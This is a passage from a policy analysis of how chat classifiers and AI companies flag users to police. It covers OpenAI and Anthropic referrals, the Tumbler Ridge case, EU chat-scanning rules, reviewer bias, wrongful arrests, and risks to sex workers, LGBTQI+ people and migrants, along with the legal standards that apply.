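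To apply the right threshold, the system also needs a record of which group each user belongs to. It could infer dialect from the text, though it would make mistakes. The platform would have to ask users about their sexuality or sex work, or guess. The EU's data protection law restricts the use of information about a person's race, sex life or sexual orientation. A list of users who are gay or who sell sex would be dangerous if it leaked, and police in some countries could use it to prosecute the people it was supposed to protect. Guessing would produce a similar list, with errors, and would include people who have told nobody.

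Using a different threshold for each group also raises practical problems. The participants in a conversation may belong to different groups, and it isn't obvious whose threshold should apply. If users could choose their own category, a groomer could claim to be a sex worker to get a more lenient threshold.

A platform can get some of the benefit without this information by setting thresholds by service instead of by person, with a high one on a dating app that verifies its users are adults and a lower one in a children's game. Chehbouni and colleagues similarly suggest that different thresholds may suit different deployments. Setting thresholds by service would help online daters most and do little for a gay couple who talk on a general messaging app.

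A developer could also collect innocent conversations from volunteers in each group, measure the false positive rates, and choose a single threshold that keeps every group below the limit. The platform would then not need to know which group a user belongs to. In the invented example, the threshold would have to rise until the group's rate fell from 5.5% to 1%, and the rate for everyone else would probably then be well below 0.5%. Recall would fall for everyone, so children across the whole platform would be less protected because the classifier wrongly flags one group more often. The method also protects only the groups that someone has thought to test and whose members are willing to share their private messages.

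## From a flag to police action, and what a wrong flag does

Wherever a company sets its threshold, the classifier only produces a list of suspects. People then decide what happens to the users on it, first at the company, sometimes at a clearing house, and finally at a police force. At each stage someone can drop an innocent person's case, or pass it on in a way that makes it seem stronger than it was.

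How a flag reaches the police depends on the suspected crime. US law requires online companies to report apparent child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of them. Since 2024, they must also report apparent attempts to entice a child. The law doesn't require them to search for either. The centre works out which police force is responsible, often in another country, and forwards the report. There is no equivalent clearing house for threats of violence, and companies largely decide for themselves whether to call the police.

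### OpenAI's referrals

OpenAI has described how it handles violent threats. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or a conversation. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A limited number of cases get a longer investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. Users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but OpenAI doesn't mention any way to contest a referral to the police, which a user might first hear about from an officer.

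The standard for calling the police seems to have loosened. In a 2025 post quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism, OpenAI wrote that it might refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to the police. By April 2026 the wording was an imminent and credible risk of harm, and reviewers could refer a user who had never mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. There is a good reason for this, since someone planning an attack may not type out the plan. But when a message contains fewer specifics, the decision depends more on the reviewer's impression of the writer, which leaves more room for prejudice.

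OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 in a post on 30 October, and wrote that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, the post omits the countries and agencies that received the referrals and the number of arrests or charges, so nobody outside the company can calculate the referrals' precision. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI makes roughly one referral per million users per quarter, or fewer. This low rate is reassuring about the scale of any harm, but it doesn't show that OpenAI referred the right people.

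The company supported its claim with links to two news stories, the first about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The second was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, accused of discussing over two months how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

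If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The lawyer's complaint still matters for other cases, because the replies can change how a message reads, for example by showing that the user was drafting a crime story. Fifty-four days before 13 August is 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began, and it can't be one of the 200.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to including particular statistics. To provide any evidence about demographic bias, the reports would need to include the number of referrals the police found baseless, broken down at least by the language of the conversation.

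### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter attacked the town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to involve the police. The company decided against involving them because it found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company discovered a second account belonging to the shooter only after the shooter's name became public.

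So the classifier had flagged the right person, and people decided not to refer the account to the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer, more flexible criteria. In the same letter, O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds in the company's automated systems. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities about the chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

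This case is probably the strongest argument for passing more flags to the police, but it was selected by its outcome. To judge the June 2025 decision fairly, one would need to know how many other users had written similar things and then harmed nobody, and O'Leary's letter doesn't give that number. If there were five, OpenAI should probably have reported them all. If there were 50,000, the police could not have followed them up, and nearly all the people they questioned would have been harmless.

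The lawsuit also changes the company's incentives. A company can apply the earlier threshold formula, F / (F + M), to its own losses, with F as the cost of a wrong referral and M as the cost of a missed attacker. If the two cost it the same, it loses least by referring anyone it considers at least 50% likely to be dangerous. If lawsuits make a missed attacker nine times as expensive as a wrong referral, the threshold falls to 10%. This calculation includes the harm to a wrongly referred user only if that user can make the company pay for it, and many would never learn where the police got their information.

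### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from news reports. In one, a user wrote on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and he named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company told San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

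Six weeks after those messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night she said that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a review team read them, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her on a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Most readers would find both sets of messages alarming, so the cases are poor evidence of how Anthropic treats doubtful ones. Its published policies don't make this clear either. By Brinsa's reading, they state what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or above what threshold. If Anthropic has a rule that reserves referrals for imminent danger, the gap of more than three days in San Francisco would be hard to reconcile with it.

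### Scanning private messages in Europe

Companies need an exemption to scan private messages in the European Union, because the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. A temporary exemption adopted in 2021 let messaging and email services search voluntarily for child sexual abuse. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend it unchanged for two years. Talks with the Parliament broke down on 16 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), and the exemption lapsed on 3 April.

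Reports continued to arrive after the lapse, as the German police figures for June show. Some companies may have kept scanning, and some reports come from public posts and stored files, which the exemption never covered.

In July, EU governments adopted a new exemption (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026), which runs until 3 April 2028. Amendments from the Parliament exclude end-to-end encrypted messages (CADE Project, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, 2026), so the exemption does not cover WhatsApp or Signal. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan. The exclusion protects a couple who talk on WhatsApp, but not two people flirting through the built-in messages of a dating app that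 lacks this encryption.

According to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), the new rules say companies should scan text only to find patterns that give concrete reasons for suspicion, using technology that cannot deduce the substance of what people wrote. For grooming, those reasons should rest on objective risk factors such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.

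A detector that followed these principles would flag far fewer consenting adults than one that reacts to sexual vocabulary. However, a platform can't apply the age test reliably unless it verifies its users' ages. A large language model that processes a whole chat and generates an explanation for its verdict also clearly does deduce the substance. Also, the principles appear in the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation but don't bind companies as its articles do.

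The same recitals call for a complaints procedure and mention cases in which a company has reported harmless content to the police. Companies should delete data once they no longer need it, and no later than 12 months after the detection. They should also publish the number and share of false positives for each technology, and count grooming cases separately from abuse material. According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), this duty to publish begins on 1 February 2027. The figures should let readers check whether Yubo's error rates are typical, but the required statistics include no breakdown by group.

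Governments and the Parliament disagree about what a permanent law should allow. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises their positions from a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November.

| Position | Known abuse images | New abuse images | Grooming | Who decides to scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company |
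| Several other governments | Yes | Yes | No | The company |
| Some governments | Yes | No | No | The company |
| Parliament | Yes | No | No | A judge, for specific users |

The Parliament's position would require companies to stop scanning chats for grooming, which would remove both the risk of wrong flags from that scanning and whatever protection it gives. France and Hungary have called grooming detection a red line.

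The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for further negotiations, which is several steps short of adopting a law. The day before, Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, predicted that they would approve it and publicised an open letter from nearly 600 scientists opposing the plans. Reuter covered the meeting the same afternoon without reporting a result. The next talks are due on 8 December, but Reuter considers a deal far from certain. If there is no deal, the temporary rules continue.

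The protection of encrypted messages is also back in dispute. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent law, but Ireland, which chairs the Council, has since proposed removing their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow software on a person's phone to check messages before they are encrypted.

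### Whether reviewers correct the machine

All of these systems rely on people to catch the classifier's mistakes. If f is the false positive rate and s is the share of wrong flags that reviewers let through, then

share of innocent conversations reported = f × s

In the earlier invented example, a classifier wrongly flagged 5.5% of one group's innocent conversations and 0.5% of everyone else's. If reviewers let through a tenth of the wrong flags in both cases, they spare 90% of the people affected, but the group is still 11 times as likely to be wrongly reported. If they misread the group's dialect and let through a fifth of the wrong flags on its members, the group becomes 22 times as likely. Reviewers who knew the dialect well and let through only one in a hundred of those flags would almost close the gap.

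Most research on how reviewers behave in practice concerns machines other than language models. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed London police testing live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The system produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers rejected 16 of these, over a third, as implausible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Even after this review, the system had correctly identified only eight of the 22 people they stopped and misidentified the other 14, nearly two thirds.

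Staff on a child-abuse hotline near Pittsburgh did better. They use a statistical risk score, calculated from government records, to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

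Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later compared the hotline staff's decisions with what the score alone would have produced. Following the score would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points under the staff's actual decisions. So human review can reduce the racial disparity that a score would produce, as well as its errors, at least when the staff are experienced.

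Reviewers may also accept a machine's advice selectively. In Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. The 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The same experiment with 1,345 civil servants found no such effect, possibly because it took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to accuse innocent parents, many of them from ethnic minorities, of benefit fraud. Neither group trusted the algorithm more than the human expert, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to advice just because it comes from a computer.

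The way a computer presents its results can also influence the person reviewing them. Dror and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners lists of candidate matches from a police database and secretly changed the order. Across 55,200 comparisons, the examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the print was near the top of the list, where the computer normally puts the most likely matches. Labelling a chat "grooming, 0.97" may influence a moderator in the same way. Hiding the score until the moderator has made a first judgement would be a simple precaution.

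The hotline staff probably did well because they had other evidence, including what the caller had told them. London's officers had little evidence except a face. A chat reviewer has more than the officers but less than the hotline staff. Reading the whole conversation could help the reviewer recognise an idiom that a classifier misclassified, and Sap and colleagues' labelling experiment suggests that instructions about dialect would also help. The reviewer is less likely to resolve a flag that depends on a participant's age, because they have the same text as the classifier and can't ask the people involved.

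### The father who photographed his son

The best-known victim of a wrong flag is a San Francisco father whom Kashmir Hill identified only as Mark in the New York Times in 2022. In February 2021 his toddler's genitals were swollen, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. Mark's phone copied them to his Google account. Two days later an image classifier, not a language model, flagged them as possible child abuse. Hash matching, which finds copies of known images, would not have flagged them because they were new.

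Google closed the account. Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, along with his Google phone number. The company reported him to the clearing house, and San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history. The detective concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark, because neither his phone nor his email worked. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him. Hill found a second father, in Texas, whose story was almost the same.

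Google told Hill that its staff review such images before reporting them, but that review did not prevent the report on Mark. The detective reached the right conclusion, but only after searching through most of Mark's private life. A wrongly flagged sex worker or closeted gay man might have much more to lose from such a search than from the original accusation.

### Wrongful arrests

Some police forces have arrested people largely because software flagged them. The documented American cases mostly involve facial recognition rather than language models. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. She had never been to North Dakota and could prove where she was at the time of the fraud. A judge dismissed the charges on 24 December, after she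 had spent more than five months in jail. The software's maker had said that trained officers must independently corroborate any match.

Vagle also cites the New York arrest of a Black man whom the software had misidentified. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams, who is also Black, in front of his family in 2020 and held him for about 30 hours over a theft of watches. Before the arrest, they had put his photograph in a line-up to confirm the computer's match, but the security contractor who picked him out had only watched the shop's video. The line-up therefore added almost nothing to the match, because the contractor was comparing the same picture with the same face.

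The closest case to a text classifier's mistake is a 2017 arrest in the West Bank. A Palestinian construction worker posted on Facebook a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's translation software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and released him after a few hours. Translation software is related to today's language models. The error harmed a member of a minority because the police couldn't read his language, and an Arabic reader would have quickly cleared him.

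### Sex workers

The evidence on sex workers in this part concerns ordinary policing and the closure of websites, not language models, but it shows what a flag could expose someone to. Platt and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies from many countries and pooled nine on violence. Sex workers who had experienced repressive policing, such as arrest or the confiscation of condoms, had about three times the odds of suffering sexual or physical violence. The studies were observational, so some of the link may arise because police and violent clients concentrate on the same places. It is also plausible that repressive policing increases violence, because people who fear arrest rush negotiations with clients and avoid reporting attacks.

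Migrants also risk deportation. US immigration law can bar a non-citizen who has engaged in prostitution within the previous ten years, even without a criminal conviction. Canada forbids temporary residents to work for businesses in the sex trade. An officer who follows up a trafficking flag and finds a willing migrant sex worker may therefore find no trafficker but still have grounds to deport her. In Norway, where selling sex is legal, Amnesty International (2016) documented that police pressed landlords to evict sex workers and that some migrant women who reported violence lost their homes or were deported.

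Lost income is a more common harm. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) surveyed sex workers after the US government shut Backpage and a new law made websites liable for advertisements that facilitate prostitution or trafficking. Of the 98 who worked online, 72% reported greater economic instability and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. A false trafficking flag would usually affect one advertiser instead of a whole market, but a person whose account is closed loses both clients and the means of screening them.

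### LGBTQI+ people

Police in several countries already use dating apps to find gay and transgender people. In 2023 Human Rights Watch reported on five countries in the Middle East and North Africa, drawing partly on interviews with 90 LGBT people. It documented 20 cases in which security forces in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan trapped someone through Grindr or Facebook, typically by posing as a possible date. It also documented 45 arbitrary arrests of people the authorities had targeted online. Officers searched the detainees' phones for photographs and chats to use against them. Egyptian prosecutors bring such cases under laws against "debauchery". None of these methods involved a language model.

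A wrong grooming flag could give police the same evidence without a fake profile. Reports from American companies cross borders, as the Brazilian case shows. If a detector mistook two men's messages for grooming and police in a country that punishes homosexuality received the report, they might see that both men were adults and still prosecute them for homosexuality. This scenario is hypothetical. The company or the clearing house could prevent it by not sending such countries reports with weak evidence that a child is involved, but some abused children there might then go without help.

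Outing does harm even where same-sex relationships are legal. In 2021 an American Catholic official, Jeffrey Burrill, resigned after a Catholic news site used commercially available location data to link him to Grindr. That case also involved no language model, but software that scans schoolchildren's writing is a closer parallel. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that such monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Of teachers whose schools used it, 44% knew of a student the police had contacted over a flag. The survey relies on people's memories and doesn't separate language models from simple keyword lists, but it suggests that a flag can reveal a teenager's sexuality before anyone checks whether the flag was correct.

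### People who date online

Public cases of police pursuing two adults who were dating because a grooming detector flagged them are hard to find. Such cases may be rare, or the people involved may stay silent to avoid being associated with the accusation. The nearest evidence comes from account bans. In 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned. More than 100 people contacted the BBC to say that Meta had wrongly banned them. Some described losing businesses, losing sleep and fearing that the police would come. The reports don't establish what kind of software made the mistakes. Meta reinstated several of the accounts after journalists asked about them, having earlier rejected the users' appeals.

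## Should police act directly on these flags?

A detector that sometimes flags the wrong person might still be worth using. Supporters and critics of police using these detectors disagree partly about facts, such as how often flags are wrong, and partly about who should bear the harm from mistakes. Some of the most useful evidence comes from other software that police already act on, including programs that flag drivers based on their routes.

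### The case for police use

Supporters usually begin by arguing that there is too much material for police to read. Tens of thousands of escort advertisements are posted each day in North America, and Germany's federal police received over 200,000 reports of suspected child abuse material in 2024. Without software, officers have to choose cases more or less arbitrarily or wait for a complaint, which may never come. Software may also find what people have overlooked. Police in Cape May County, New Jersey, used AI to look for missed clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

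But software can also increase the number of reports police have to review. Human Rights Watch cites a 2024 report which found that platforms have an incentive to overreport suspected child abuse material, leaving police too overwhelmed to identify the perpetrators. The volume of reports is therefore a stronger argument for a classifier that ranks the reports police already have than for one that looks for new suspects.

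Supporters also argue that harm to a child is so serious that it justifies many fruitless inquiries. Under the earlier threshold formula, F / (F + M), if an inquiry into an innocent person does a hundredth of the harm of missing a groomer, police should follow up any flag that is at least 1% likely to be correct. The same reasoning applies to threats of violence, and Tumbler Ridge is the main example of the harm an unreported threat can lead to.

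However, F depends on what the police do and to whom. A quick check of whether an account belongs to an adult does little harm, but a visit from two officers could make a migrant sex worker lose her home or reveal a gay teenager's sexuality to his parents. A flag may therefore justify the check but not the visit.

Finally, supporters point out that police without classifiers still rely on their own judgment, which may be prejudiced and is hard to examine. A former US Border Patrol official described the agency's route-analysis software to the Associated Press as a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to develop in the field. In principle, an auditor can run software on a million test cases to see whom it picks out, which nobody can do with an officer's hunch.

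### Are algorithms less biased than officers?

Police officers' errors fall unequally on different groups, which is the best reply to critics who object that a classifier's errors may do the same. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied street stops in which New York police suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon, and used what the officers knew before each stop to estimate the chance of finding one. In more than 40% of the stops, that chance was below 1%, and these stops disproportionately involved Black and Hispanic people. Some human suspicion is thus about as unreliable as the flags in the earlier invented example, where precision was 0.8%.

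The same study suggests that police could have found most of the weapons and reduced the racial disparity by making only the 6% of stops that an algorithm rated most likely to find a weapon. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion about bail in New York. In their simulation, an algorithm that chose which defendants to release cut missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, and could also reduce racial disparities.

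Both results estimate what would have happened if people had followed an algorithm, but in practice people may not follow it. In 2011, Kentucky made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Albright (2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants, and that the racial gap in bail decisions grew.

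Algorithms can also repeat the bias in police records. Lum and Isaac (2016) fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into a published algorithm that predicts where crime will happen. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

A trial in Los Angeles had a more reassuring result. Police patrolled locations chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human crime analysts on others, in random order. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two sets of days. Some caution is needed because two of the three researchers had helped found the company that sold the software. Policing Insight notes that some researchers believe predictive policing is no worse for minorities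 than ordinary policing. It adds that arrest rates are not the only concern, because police may turn probabilities into routine decisions without checking them.

The two studies may have reached different results because they used different kinds of crime data. Victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that the Los Angeles software tried to predict, whereas records of drug crime largely reflect where police look for drugs. If so, a grooming detector trained on cases that children or parents reported would reproduce less police bias than one trained on stings, in which officers choose where to look.

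Auditing also caught faults in OxRec, a program that Dutch probation officers used about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and could discriminate. The justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the case, which supports the claim that software can be audited, though officers had used the program on many people before the audit.

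None of this research compares a language model's flags with the judgment of officers who read the same chats. Researchers could give the model and the officers the same proven grooming cases, mixed with innocent chats from several groups, and count the errors. Until someone does this, any claim that a grooming detector is more or less fair than a detective is untested.

### AI-prompted stops and raids

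Laperruque (2026) warns in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that police are beginning to use AI to justify actions that evidence should justify. The article's American examples mostly involve systems other than language models.

| System | What it analyses | What officers do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Border Patrol's route analysis | Number plates recorded by roadside cameras | Ask local police to stop a driver |
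| Border Patrol's targeting teams | Financial activity and other data | Ask local police to stop a person |
| ELITE, a tool for immigration raids | Government and commercial records | Choose homes to search and areas to raid |
| Mobile Fortify, an immigration app | Faces scanned in the street | Decide whether to detain someone |

These systems are weak evidence of whether a text classifier would misread dialect or queer speech, but better evidence of how officers behave when software directs their attention.

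*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes how the route analysis leads to a stop. Cameras record each plate and its location, and over time the system builds a record of where the vehicle usually goes. An algorithm flags unusual routes, such as a quick trip to the border region and back, and agents examine the result. They may then ask local police to stop the driver, which police call a "whisper stop". The local officer looks for an ordinary traffic offence to justify the stop, so the driver never learns about the flag.

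In February 2025, after a request from the Border Patrol, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He was carrying parcels from immigrant communities in South Carolina to the border. A search found no contraband, but an officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from Latino customers who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the employer estimated the legal costs at $20,000. The officer had treated an ordinary habit in one community as evidence of crime, much as developers of trafficking classifiers have treated sex workers' safety precautions as warning signs.

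Gaps in the data can also look suspicious. Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties, told Stanley that an officer stopped her on a road trip in September 2025 because of her travel pattern (*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*, 2026). The officer doubted that she had been in New Orleans because no camera there had recorded her car. She cleared herself with a leaflet from a whiskey museum. This is only her account, but it resembles the stops that Tau and Burke documented from police and court records.

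No one outside the agency knows how often these flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that officers found contraband in 85% of cases once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another region knew of no seizure that came from plate patterns alone. A Texas deputy who had found nothing in a driver's car said this happened "nine times out of 10". The known cases probably overrepresent innocent drivers, who have more reason than smugglers to sue or talk to reporters. The Border Patrol's parent agency says that plate readers help it disrupt criminal networks and that strict policies govern their use.

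Of Laperruque's other examples, ELITE shows less about suspicion than Mobile Fortify does. ELITE gives each target an "address confidence" score, which estimates where a person lives rather than whether that person has broken the law. More worryingly, an immigration officer testifying about an Oregon raid based on the tool did not know what data its recommendations came from. The claim about Mobile Fortify rests on the account of Bennie Thompson, a Democratic member of Congress, rather than on a published rule. He says immigration officials told him that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies someone as a foreigner.

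### Suspicion without evidence about the individual

Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that police once used plate records to investigate existing suspects and now use them to decide whom to suspect. Greenwood (2026) points out in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* that the older use has obvious value, for example in finding stolen cars. The objection to the newer use is that a driver may have done nothing except resemble people who turned out to be smugglers.

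A text flag can have a firmer basis than a flag for an unusual route. Driving to the border and back is never a crime, but sending a sexual message to a child is, and the message itself is evidence. This is the best reply to the objection, and it applies when an officer reads the message and has good reason to think the recipient is a child, but not when the officer has only the score, since a chat between two consenting adults may score just as high.

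A mistaken flag is harder to challenge when police conceal it. In parallel construction, police hide the original source of their suspicion by citing evidence they gathered later. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its plate readers. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training slide on facial recognition: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." *Digital Parallel Construction*, in Criminal Legal News, explains that if a report leaves out the AI step, the defence can't properly contest whether police had grounds for suspicion. Concealment also weakens the argument that software can be audited, since outsiders can't audit a program they don't know police used.

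### Old records and new models

Police use could also create the kind of feedback loop seen in predictive patrols. Suppose two groups write in different dialects and each contains 100 groomers. A detector catches 80 in one group and 40 in the other because it is more sensitive to the first group's way of writing. If the developer trains the next version on the people caught, the training data will contain twice as many offenders from the first group as from the second, even though both groups have the same number. The next detector may then treat the first group's dialect as stronger evidence of guilt.

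Salon (2026) reports the concern that wrongly suspected people keep a label in police systems even after officers clear them. A later model could count the old suspicion against them, especially if nobody recorded why the inquiry ended.

Developers can weaken this loop by taking some of their labels from sources that don't depend on earlier flags, such as victims' reports or a random sample of unflagged chats. The random sample would reveal groomers the detector misses. But if one chat in 10,000 is grooming, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 private conversations to find each case, so checking the detector's fairness this way would invade many innocent people's privacy.

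### People who stop asking for help

People who fear the police may avoid services that keep records. Brayne (2014) used two large American surveys to compare people who had been stopped, arrested, convicted or imprisoned with people who had not. The first group was less likely to use hospitals, banks, schools and formal employment, but no less likely to take part in religious or community groups, which keep fewer records. Fear of being traced is therefore a more likely explanation than a general withdrawal from society, although the surveys can't rule out other differences between the groups.

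Maryland provides a closer parallel to chatbots that report their users. In the late 1980s, the state began requiring psychiatrists to report child sexual abuse that patients disclosed during treatment. Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991) reported that patients at one clinic had disclosed about 21 cases a year before the change and none afterwards. The law did not help the authorities find more abused children. The study covered only one clinic and had no comparison group, but the fall to zero is hard to dismiss. People who want help with violent thoughts or sexual feelings about children might similarly stop confiding in a chatbot once they know its maker calls the police.

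Supporters can reply that inaction also discourages people from reporting. A child who reports a groomer and sees nothing happen may not report the next one. Police could also promise not to use a trafficking flag to prosecute or deport the person advertised. California already bars police from arresting people for prostitution when they report a serious crime. But that protection is for people who approach the police, and police acting on a classifier's flag would be approaching people who hadn't contacted them.

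### Using a detector against another group

A government could also use a grooming detector to target a group it treats as criminal. With a prompted language model, this would only require replacing the policy describing grooming with one describing homosexuality, abortion or sex work.

Chehbouni and colleagues mention a 2022 case in which Facebook gave Nebraska police a mother and daughter's private messages, which became evidence in an abortion prosecution. Police already had suspects and a warrant, so they did not use a classifier to find the messages. A classifier would let police search for people nobody had reported.

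The Border Patrol's cameras show how a surveillance system can expand beyond its original purpose. A 2017 policy document stated that the agency might install hidden plate readers for a set period and remove them when an investigation ended. Tau and Burke found that many had become permanent and that the network now monitors drivers far from any border.

The usual reply is that refusing to build a grooming detector would leave children less protected without stopping a repressive government, which can download an open model and write its own prompt. This is probably right about the classifier, but access to everyone's messages is much harder to obtain, and a system that scans private chats and reports to the police already provides it. Critics raised this concern in 2021 when Apple planned to check photos on iPhones against a database of abuse images. Apple said it would refuse any government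 request to add other images, but dropped the plan the following year.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

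The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because a police force could add other information to a personality profile, although the Commission's guidelines say that information must be real, substantial and meaningful. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines also allow AI to classify actual behaviour, such as conduct in a crowd that suggests someone is about to commit a crime, provided a person meaningfully assesses the result. A flag based on what someone wrote to a child seems closer to this example than to a personality profile. A program that scored people's likelihood of grooming from their sexuality, dialect and friends would be much closer to what the ban covers.

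The ban covers police and those acting on their behalf. It may also cover a private company that screens people because the law requires it to, as banks do for money laundering. It probably doesn't cover a messaging company that chooses to scan its own users' chats. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, which the guidelines do not clearly separate from law enforcement.

Police systems that escape the ban may still count as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and checks for bias. Mishcon de Reya notes that a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes law enforcement among those areas. However, EU lawmakers have postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European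 Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the design changes significantly first. A police force that starts using a text classifier in 2026 could therefore run it for nearly four years before the duties apply.

### Reasonable suspicion in the United States

American police need reasonable suspicion of a crime before they stop someone. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court required officers to point to "specific and articulable facts" rather than a hunch. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues police over stops, describes the rule as a ban on stopping people first and justifying the stop later.

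It is unclear whether a classifier's flag would meet this standard, and two Supreme Court cases support different answers. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. The Court held that this did not justify a search, even though police found the gun, because they had no way to judge whether the caller was reliable. A flag from a detector with unknown precision has the same weakness. But in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Court allowed agents to detain an airline passenger who had paid cash, checked no luggage and flown from Honolulu to Miami for just two days. Each fact was consistent with innocence, but the Court held that together they justified the stop, even though they also appeared in a profile of drug couriers. An officer who could list the facts behind a flag would be in a stronger position than one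 who could cite only the score.

The rule also doesn't cover many police actions. Officers don't need reasonable suspicion to read someone's public posts or to knock on a door and ask questions. The Court decided in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a traffic stop for a real offence is lawful even if the officer has a hidden motive.

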